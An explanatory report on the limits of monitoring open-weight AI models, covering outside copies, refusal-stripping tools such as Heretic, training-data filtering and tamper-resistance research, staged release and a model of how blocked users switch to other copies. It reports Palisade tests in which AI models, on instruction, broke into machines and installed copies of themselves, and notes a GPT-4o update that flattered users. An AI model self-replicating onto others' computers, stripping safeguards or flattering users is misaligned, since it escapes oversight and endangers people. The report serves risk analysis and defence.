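# Monitoring an Open-Weight AI Model When Anyone Can Run the Same Weights

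## What is an open-weight model, and what does monitoring one involve?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, billions or even trillions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. When someone types a question into a language model, a computer splits the text into tokens (words and pieces of words), then uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The program that does this is fairly short, and for open-weight models it is usually public too. The weights are the expensive part. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that the British government publishes.

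An organisation that deploys such a model usually records its inputs and outputs, blocks some requests and limits what the model can access. The copy it runs under its own logging, filters, permissions and review is its *monitored deployment*. Any copy of the same model that runs without that monitoring is an *outside copy*. Anyone can start an outside copy of an open-weight model without telling the organisation or the developer.

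### Running the weights

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large an open-weight model can be. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights stored at four bits (half a byte) each, so they should take up about 1.4 terabytes. The download is larger because the format needs some extra numbers for scaling. Hyperstack, which rents out graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic), measured it at 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, but running the model is harder. To answer at a useful speed, the GPUs need the weights in their own fast memory, and Google Cloud notes that Kimi K3 needs more of it than most single machines have.

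vLLM is a free program for serving language models, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) contains the one command that starts the model on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. People who own no such server can rent. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older GPUs at $64 an hour, and had it answering eleven minutes after starting the software. That was a single run by a vendor with GPUs to rent out, so it is better evidence of the price than of how the arrangement would hold up from day to day. Smaller models need far less. In August 2026 Meta released Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, and worked with Apple to tune it for a desktop Mac, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

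### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to a service. Some services also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, but these customers never hold the weights either. Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning and also publishes open-weight models, explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this arrangement lets the host monitor use, maintain its guardrails and revoke access.

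Open-weight models are not necessarily open-source. Open-source software comes with the code anyone needs to rebuild the program and a licence that puts few limits on its use. By that standard, an open-source model would include its training code and training data, and most developers publish neither. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, counts Kimi among the models that can be both open-weight and open-source. But NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the size and collection of the training data as undisclosed, so by this stricter standard K3 is only open-weight.

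Licences vary too. The French company Mistral lets anyone download its Large 4, retrain it and use it commercially, but offering it to others as a service requires a separate licence, as news.at reports in *Mistral Large 4*. That condition matters to people who worry about a lawsuit, but it doesn't technically prevent anyone from running the model. The missing training data doesn't either, because it is needed to rebuild the model but not to run it.

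### One request through a monitored deployment

Suppose an insurance company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers as an assistant for its staff, and a claims handler asks it to find a customer's file and email the customer a summary.

The handler first logs in, which ties the request to a named account that the company can later investigate or suspend. An input filter, typically a smaller model or a set of rules, then scores the text for signs of an attack or a forbidden use before it reaches Kimi K3. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the server returns that reasoning in a separate field so the company can scan it for signs of a harmful plan. An output filter then checks the answer before the handler sees it.

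Sending the email works differently, because a language model can only produce text. When an operator connects the model to tools, some of its text is a request in an agreed format, such as to open a file or send a message to an address. An ordinary program picks out the request and runs the permission check, which looks up whether this handler may read this file and whether the assistant may write to outside addresses. If the action is allowed, the program carries it out with the company's credentials. Every step is recorded in a log. Human review comes last, when a supervisor approves the email before it goes out or someone reads the flagged entries at the end of the week.

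According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, measures of this kind can prevent many unintentional harms but work less well against people who design attacks to get past them. A chat service with millions of users moves too fast for human review, and reviewers tend to trust the machine too much.

A stranger who downloads Kimi K3 gets the weights and a little code and configuration. The insurer's logins, filters, permission tables, logs and supervisors are in separate software and procedures that the insurer wrote or bought. The options in vLLM's start command spread the weights over eight GPUs, speed up loading, and separate the reasoning and the tool requests from the rest of the text. None of them sets up an identity check or a content filter, so whoever runs the command decides whether to add those.

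When OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it called the accompanying document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would be building the systems. OpenAI warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some of these people would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its services. Some developers publish a filter with the weights, but the filter is a separate program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as very valuable to release but trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

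A download does include whatever training has put into the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes safeguards built into the model from the scaffolding around it. A trained tendency to refuse certain requests is built into the model, so it will still work on a stranger's machine, at least until the stranger changes the weights. But neither the insurer nor Moonshot AI receives a record of the refusal, and neither can suspend a user who has no account.

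### Who does the monitoring

The insurer in the example monitors its own servers. It could instead have sent its requests to Moonshot AI's own Kimi K3 service or to a cloud host. According to TechCentral.ie, for example, Meta's open-weight Muse Spark Open is available through Google Cloud, Amazon's SageMaker and the Dutch company Nebius.

How a model is hosted determines who can see the requests and who can cut off a user. A developer that serves its own model can see the requests sent to that service and act on them. For example, according to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that were misusing Claude in a case related to biological weapons. A cloud host that serves an open-weight model can similarly see its own customers' requests. A host that only rents out GPUs, on which the customer runs vLLM, may know little more than who pays the bill.

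With an open-weight model, all of these arrangements can exist at the same time, and no operator sees the others' traffic. Moonshot AI cannot see what happens on the insurer's servers, nor can the insurer see what Moonshot AI's customers type. For the insurer, Moonshot AI's own service is therefore an "outside" copy, meaning one beyond the insurer's monitoring, even if Moonshot AI monitors it carefully. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect identity checks and usage monitoring to move to the platforms that distribute a model and the organisations that deploy it, since users no longer have to go through the developer to reach the model.

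### Exact copies and modified copies

An exact copy of a model has the same weights, bit for bit. Anyone can confirm this with a checksum, a short number computed from a file that changes if the file does. Given the same text, an exact copy computes the same probabilities, apart from tiny differences in how chips round their results. Its answers to a user can still differ, because the program running it normally picks each token at random according to those probabilities, and because operators put different standing instructions before the user's text.

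A modified copy has different weights because someone has compressed it, fine-tuned it or removed its refusals. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so four-bit compression rounds every weight to one of sixteen values on its scale. Each change is small, but Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and each layer works on the slightly altered results of the one before. Where two candidate tokens were nearly tied, the other one may now come out ahead, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

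Moonshot AI dealt with this by applying the four-bit rounding during the later stages of training, so K3's original weights are four-bit. Mistral publishes both a main version of Large 4 and a compressed one for NVIDIA's recent chips, news.at reports. Two people who download "Mistral Large 4" from the official source may therefore have different weights.

Fine-tuning often changes more of a model's behaviour than the person intended, because each training example adjusts many weights at once, including some that affect behaviour unrelated to the new data. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training even when the person fine-tuning it means no harm. Compression can have similar effects. Casper and colleagues list it among the changes that researchers have found to impair safety. Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals, a procedure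 known as "abliteration". CBS News counted more than 8,000 results for that term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

An organisation's test results from its own deployment apply most directly to exact copies running under the same instructions, and apply less to other copies the more those copies have been altered. The organisation's own copy may also be an altered one. If the insurer has fine-tuned Kimi K3 on ten years of claims, its model differs from the original that strangers have.

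### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could do this because users' requests ran on weights it held. Casper and colleagues compare this episode with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights four months later and which had over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI has no access to those copies, and it acknowledged at the release that attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models for harm and that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access afterwards.

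A developer can still take the files down after releasing a model. The UK AI Security Institute thinks this slows the spread, and it probably deters many casual users. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it, run it or upload it elsewhere, including in another country. Partly for this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

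Repairs have the same problem. If Moonshot AI finds a flaw in Kimi K3 and publishes corrected weights, the insurer will presumably install them. People who find the flaw useful will not, and neither will people who never hear of the correction. The insurer also benefits from this arrangement, because nobody can alter or withdraw its copy without its consent.

Some developers delay publishing a model's weights because they can't undo it. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened a service, and published the weights last. Mistral offered Large 4 through its own service on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. For those 23 days, Large 4 was in effect a closed model, which Mistral could have changed or withdrawn for every customer.

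After that date, an organisation that deploys the model controls only its own copy. The guarantees it can still give customers or a regulator will depend on which harms require the organisation's own data and systems and which require only the model. If someone steals or discloses the weights of a closed model (a leak), unauthorised copies also run without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall them. Developers of open-weight models have deliberately put themselves in a similar position, but it is not yet clear how much of their experience applies to leaks.

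## Who runs the unmonitored copies, and what still restrains them?

Nobody keeps a register of outside copies. The closest thing to a census covers only copies whose owners have left them open to strangers. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, accepts requests only from that computer by default, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security laboratory SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days.

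Most hosts appeared only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them exactly once, while about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than a hundred times each and produced three quarters of the observations. More than half of the hosts were on fixed telecom lines, a category that includes home internet connections. When SentinelLABS grouped the same hosts more broadly, the largest cloud companies accounted for 32%, as did home and telecom networks. Up to a fifth fitted no category. The owners therefore seem to be a mixture of hobbyists, small firms on rented servers and customers of the big clouds. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine if someone complains, but usually no outsider can switch off a computer in someone's home.

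Most of the copies are small. The most common size, found on 26% of hosts, was 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the compressions the researchers observed were four-bit. A four-bit model of that size takes up four to seven gigabytes, at half a byte per weight, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 is at least two hundred times larger. The three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, none of them recent.

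About 48% of the hosts advertised that they could use tools, though a host that supports tools may have nothing important connected to them. At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, gave the model standing instructions from a ready-made "uncensored" template. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read the instructions only where a host returned them in its replies.

A scan of this kind misses every machine left on Ollama's default setting, company servers behind a firewall, and anyone who uses a different program. The 175,108 hosts it found therefore represent careless owners and leave out careful companies and criminals. These hosts may also have users their owners don't know about, because anyone who finds an open host can send it requests for free. The owner pays for the electricity, and any abuse appears to come from the owner's address. SentinelLABS identified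 about 5,000 hosts that were both capable and online 87% of the time, which would suit someone writing phishing emails in bulk.

### Models without refusals

Many people who want an unmonitored model also want one that never refuses, and they can download one ready-made. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). An NPR report on WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, puts the number of abliterated models (those altered to stop them refusing requests) on the site at about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 in 2026.

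These counts depend heavily on the search. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a wider search, which included Chinese and Japanese keywords and found 17,727 candidate pages on Hugging Face. A language model classified 12,360 of them as connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original stripped models and 8,164 held compressed re-uploads, which are the most useful versions for someone with a home computer. There are therefore a few thousand distinct stripped models, each with two or three compressed versions on average.

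A free tool called Heretic produced a large share of the unmonitored copies, if its author's figures are right. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded those models 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Even if the download figure is accurate, it isn't a count of users. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, warns that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate such totals. It also notes that downloads can undercount users, since a company can download a model once and then serve it to any number of people.

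The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware. Weidmann says he did the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that the problem affects all open models. A developer who relies on refusals should therefore expect that anyone who wants to remove them can do so in about an afternoon.

The people who use a model with its safeguards removed are often not the ones who removed them. Tse and colleagues divide those who might misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with the resources of a model developer. They point out that ordinary users never have to do the difficult work of modifying a model, because one professional team can do it and publish the result for everybody.

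Most of what these users do with the models is unknown, because the models run on private computers and don't need the internet. Nobody has good figures on how common each use is, and WXXI News could offer only anecdotes. Some people on X said they used the models to make pornography. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a person who wanted to make scam calls. The same report describes security researchers who use stripped models in their work, and a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist plots.

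### Copies that a model makes

In all these cases a person decided to start the copy. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, reported tests in which AI models started copies on other people's computers. Each model could run commands on a network, and the researchers asked it to break into a target machine and set up a working open-weight Qwen model there.

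Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion weights, copied itself in 33% of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% to 19%. Several closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic were also tested, but they installed Qwen's weights because their own were not available to copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Min reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that in one run, after a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine until the researchers ended the experiment.

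Palisade had planted security flaws in the targets, so the 33% success rate applies to machines that the researchers knew to be breakable. Real networks often have better protection and someone watching for intruders. A copy also needs a suitable GPU on the target machine, which most ordinary servers don't have. The models were following the researchers' instructions, so the tests don't show whether a model would try this unprompted. The tests do show that an outside copy could end up on a machine whose owner never chose to run one, but they aren't evidence that such copies are already common.

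### What hardware still prevents

The scan found small models largely because those are what people can run. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, since serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour to run Kimi K3, or about $46,000 a month around the clock. That is too much for nearly all hobbyists, but it may be an ordinary expense for a criminal business, and a group that needs the model for one afternoon would pay a few hundred dollars.

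Hardware also limits who can host a model much more than who can use one. Abliteration.ai sells access to open-weight models with their refusals removed, including Z.AI's GLM-5.3, through a web page or a programming interface, so its customers need no GPU. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company says it wants defenders to be able to imitate attackers, and it lets customers add their own guardrails, but it has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Such a service is at least easier to restrain than a downloaded copy, because it has an operator who could keep logs or refuse customers, and whom the authorities could find.

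Hardware does very little to restrain the use of small models, and the line between small and large moves as chips get cheaper and small models improve. Any other technical restraint has to be in the weights.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has that knowledge, and removing the refusal can expose it. Developers can try to keep the model from learning the material in the first place by filtering the training data. If this works, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject.

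In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed text related to biological weapons from the data. The filtering relied mainly on a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version dropped every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of the whole training run. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject, and about as well on everything else.

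The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, withstanding by the researchers' estimate over ten times more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

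However, the attack was cheap, taking about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Hyperstack charged for older chips, that would be around $70, and the newer chips presumably cost more. So the experiment shows that filtering can withstand an attack costing roughly a hundred dollars, but not whether it can withstand one costing a hundred times as much. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about fine-tuning attacks in general, and add that nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable data.

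Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested a more recent method that goes beyond filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents in one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

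| Safeguard, in a model with about 1 billion weights | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Unlearning after training, on top of filtering | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out single tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering plus suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 million |

DETER made the attacker do 20 times as much work as filtering whole documents did. The factor was only 3 in the smallest model Glarou and Jaggi trained, which had 113 million weights, so the advantage grew with model size, at least over this range. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly fifteen long novels, or about a ten-thousandth of the model's training data, and anybody can find that much medical text.

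*Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* appear to disagree, since filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in the first, while filtering alone failed after 100,000 in the second. The subjects and model sizes differ, but the measure probably matters more. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models with factual questions. *DETER* measured how well its models predicted the next token of a medical paper, and a model can get better at that by picking up the vocabulary and style before it knows much medicine. On medical questions, the DETER model at the end of a longer attack still scored below the model that had only been filtered. *DETER* also used the most effective fine-tuning settings against each model, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used one learning rate throughout. No single number describes how long filtering lasts, so a developer who quotes one should say what the attacker was trying to achieve.

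Cost may still favour the developer over an adversary. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that a developer could train the missing material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, for example to give trusted customers a complete version, but that doing the same would be quite expensive for an adversary.

An attacker may not have to retrain anything. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Someone running an outside copy can get the same effect by connecting it to a search engine. The researchers argue that the model adds little, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it. That seems right for a single fact, but less convincing for a long project that draws on hundreds of papers, where the hard part is knowing what to look for. Human experts search their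 field better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones.

Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. Certain facts about viruses are of little use outside virology, so a general model can do without them. Breaking into computers takes much the same skills as programming and defending them, and it is still unclear whether filtering can separate the two. Filtering is already the usual safeguard in models trained on genomes and proteins instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on those genomes improved some of the abilities its developers had wanted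 to limit.

Partially filtering a model's training data may achieve almost nothing. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it screened out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology, so the remaining data was apparently enough to learn from.

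### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during training, so a developer with a finished model can't use it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter a finished model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore what they removed. They often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps when outsiders tested them.

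Circuit breaking, one of the stronger safeguards, trains a model so that its internal processing of a dangerous topic becomes scrambled. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, it worked about as well as filtering, but it quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text not chosen for its biology content. An insurance company that fine-tuned such a model on its claims could plausibly destroy the safeguard without noticing. Tse and colleagues mention a worse case, in which ten unrelated training examples broke a method for making models forget. Methods that withstand more fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

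Combining methods helps a little. Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them better at resisting attacks that supplied the answer in a passage. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the passage, every defence they had tried failed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, think it is far too early to give up on this research and want more money for it. They may be right, but no developer can rely on these defences at present. Even supporters of the research hope only to make tampering difficult, since anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights.

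### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that can't stop strangers from modifying its model can at least find out how dangerous a modified version would be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not build such a model but had skilled staff, good data and several million dollars' worth of GPU time. They then modified gpt-oss as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods. They removed almost all of the model's refusals without making it less capable. They also trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser, and in hacking, using practice challenges from security competitions.

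OpenAI wanted to know whether this version would reach the level its safety rules call "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It concluded that the model did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity. Overall, the modified model did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had already judged to be below High. It answered written questions about biology very well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was slightly ahead in biology of other open-weight models of the time, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. OpenAI took this as evidence that the release would add only a little to what people could already download.

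This is a much better test than counting how often the released version refuses. It probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead, because the researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same hostile training. The weakness is that each developer compares its model with those already available, finds a small difference and releases the model, which raises the baseline for the next developer. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one even though every release looked acceptable. They recommend periodic reviews of the total increase and a stricter standard for open-weight models, because a closed model's filters and account checks can reduce some of the danger, and a downloaded model has neither.

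Few developers do even as much as OpenAI did. When Casper and colleagues looked, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. The two companies may have run some privately, but outsiders could not tell.

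Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that misjudges a closed model can correct the mistake a month later.

### Releasing in stages

Z.AI kept some of that chance to correct mistakes by giving vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and releasing the weights last. While the model was available only through a service, Z.AI could watch for unexpected uses and still change its mind. Security partners also had time to look for weaknesses that the model might help attackers exploit. Tse and colleagues present this as an example for other developers, but Z.AI co-wrote the framework and is not a neutral judge of its own release.

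Once the GLM-5.3 weights were public, the earlier release stages no longer restrained anyone, and Abliteration.ai now offers the model without refusals. Staged release gives the developer and defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

Some intermediate arrangements would let a developer keep more control for longer. The developer could publish most of a model and run the remaining layers on its own server, so that nobody could use the model without contacting the server. This would slow every answer, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there were few of them. A developer could also publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs it has encrypted, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times more. Neither arrangement would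 really make the model open-weight, since nobody outside the developer could run it independently.

### Hosting rules and legal duties

Websites that distribute models can remove the ones that break their rules. Hugging Face took down one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, while thousands of other stripped models stayed up, and Stokel-Walker questions how consistently it applies its own policy. Enforcement is hard because new models arrive constantly and testing each one takes computing time. Licence conditions that prohibit certain uses often disappear when somebody modifies and re-uploads a model. GitHub, which hosts Heretic, told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but permits code that someone could use to develop malware, because it has educational value.

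Removing stripped models from the biggest site would still reduce their use, because many casual users search there and take what they find. It would do little to stop determined users. Two thirds of the pages in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* were compressed re-uploads, which stay up when the original is deleted. Weidmann is also already working to keep Heretic available in case platforms such as Hugging Face take down the models.

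The law mostly addresses developers. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and an open licence doesn't exempt them. Tse and colleagues summarise the accompanying Code of Practice as requiring developers to evaluate the model, test it against hostile use, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

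These duties fit the period before release best. A law can require a developer to run the kind of test that OpenAI ran voluntarily, which would be a real change for developers who now publish no such results. Incident reporting is harder, because a developer can't see what happens on strangers' computers and will learn of an incident from the police or the news, if at all. The rule for modifiers may apply to a company like Abliteration.ai if it serves European customers, though it is debatable whether removing refusals changes a model enough to count. The rule is much harder to enforce against an anonymous person who uploads a model with its refusals removed. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model and causes harm with it.

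### The case for releasing weights anyway

Developers and governments know most of these risks and still favour open releases, for several reasons. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires, and can check a developer's claims. Poorer countries and small firms can build on a model they could never afford to train. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it themselves. An organisation can keep sensitive data on its own premises, as the insurer with its own copy of Kimi K3 does.

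Weidmann makes a more political argument. He told NPR that if only powerful organisations have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently, and that a very small group of companies now decides what everyone else may ask. Even someone who finds his tool reckless could think he has a point about those companies' control.

Whether open weights help defenders is harder to judge. Security teams can run a model on their own servers, adapt it to their systems and use it during an attack without depending on an outside company. Zhang doubts that this will be enough, because a defender has to protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness, and because AI tools are still too unreliable to trust in the systems that most need protecting. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. Tse and colleagues are more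 hopeful, but they expect defenders to benefit only if defences improve faster than open-weight models and the people who misuse them.

Some of the benefits and risks cannot be separated. The same privacy that protects the insurer's customers also protects the man in the chat room. Anyone a monitored deployment blocks can turn to an outside copy, including a researcher blocked by mistake. With the small, older models in the SentinelLABS scan, one more copy changes almost nothing either way. The decision is harder for the largest new models, which are only months behind the best closed ones, and the developer can make it only once. Cost still keeps most people from running these models themselves.

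## What can an organisation that monitors its own deployment still guarantee?

Suppose two people misuse the insurance company's assistant. One asks Kimi K3 to write a phishing email, a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password. The other asks it to export the medical files of 3,000 customers. The company's monitoring stops both. The first person can still get the email from an unmonitored copy of Kimi K3 or from a smaller model on a laptop. Downloading Kimi K3 won't give the second person the files, because they aren't in the model's weights.

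The phishing email is a harm through ability, meaning one that requires only the model's abilities and can happen wherever the model runs. The export is a harm through access because it requires the organisation's own data, systems or credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that show that a person or program is allowed to use a computer system.

Plenty of misuse requires both a model and something that only the organisation has. Somebody who wants to send phishing emails to an insurer's customers needs the emails and the customer list. The insurer can protect the list, but once it is out, almost any model can write the emails. It therefore helps to split a plan into steps and identify those that need something only the organisation has. Monitoring can stop the plan at those steps, even if the organisation can't control the rest.

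### Harm through ability

Suppose people try to do a particular harm with a model N times a year, counting every copy. A share m of these attempts go through the monitored deployment, and monitoring catches and blocks a share d of those, or N × m × d attempts. If every blocked user gave up, the organisation would have prevented that many harms.

Some of them don't give up. A share s of the blocked users turn to an outside copy instead, which is substitution. Their success there is q, relative to what the original attempt would have achieved, so q = 1 means that the outside copy serves them just as well. Of the blocked attempts, N × m × d × s × q therefore lead to harm anyway. Subtracting these gives:

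harm prevented = N × m × d × (1 − s × q)

Nobody has good measurements of these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. The example uses N = 1,000, m = 0.6, d = 0.9, s = 0.7 and q = 0.8, and assumes that an attempt succeeds unless someone blocks it.

| What happens to the 1,000 attempts (invented numbers) | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The user starts on an outside copy and succeeds | 400 |
| The user goes through the monitored deployment, which misses the attempt | 60 |
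| Monitoring blocks the user, who then succeeds on an outside copy | 302 |
| Monitoring blocks the user, who then fails on an outside copy | 76 |
| Monitoring blocks the user, who gives up | 162 |

The last two rows add up to about 238 prevented harms, compared with 540 if there were no substitution. The organisation would correctly log 540 blocked attempts, but a manager who reported them all as prevented harms would more than double the true figure. Monitoring that catches nine in ten of the attempts it covers has reduced the harm from all 1,000 attempts by about a quarter.

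Better detection doesn't help much. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 would be a considerable technical achievement, but it would prevent only 24 more harms, while halving s would prevent 151 more. The organisation controls d but has very little influence over s and q, which depend on how good the outside copies are and how easily people can get them.

The value of q can even exceed 1, because a copy without refusals may be more useful to a criminal than the monitored one. If nine in ten blocked users switched to such a copy and did 20% better with it, s × q would be 1.08 and the formula would give a negative number, meaning that blocking them had increased the harm. This requires nearly everyone to switch, so it is probably rare. The cost of running the largest models tends to lower q. Few people will rent a rack of GPUs to run Kimi K3 after a refusal, so many will settle for a smaller model and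 do worse, though they could instead pay a service that hosts a large model with its refusals removed.

### What is known about switching

For some harms, m is probably close to zero. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Most people who make these images don't use a monitored service, so even perfect monitoring of such services would prevent little of this harm.

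The value of s varies a lot between people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and identifies highly motivated users as the greater concern. Since people can download models with the safeguards already removed, skill probably matters less than incentive. The people who give up after one refusal may be mostly those who would have done little damage. If forty of the 540 blocked users are professionals, all forty may switch, and they may account for most of the harm. The formula counts every harm equally, so an organisation that wants a realistic estimate should calculate it separately for casual and determined users.

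In at least one documented case, a determined user carried on after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The plan had six parts, one of which used fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and complain to politicians. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead with five of the six parts.

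According to the same person's other documents, teams in the province had experimented with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. No one outside the operation knows whether another model wrote the final plan. People could have written it, as the documents claimed 300 staff in that province alone. The case is good evidence that a refusal doesn't stop a well-staffed operation, but weaker evidence that an open-weight model replaced ChatGPT.

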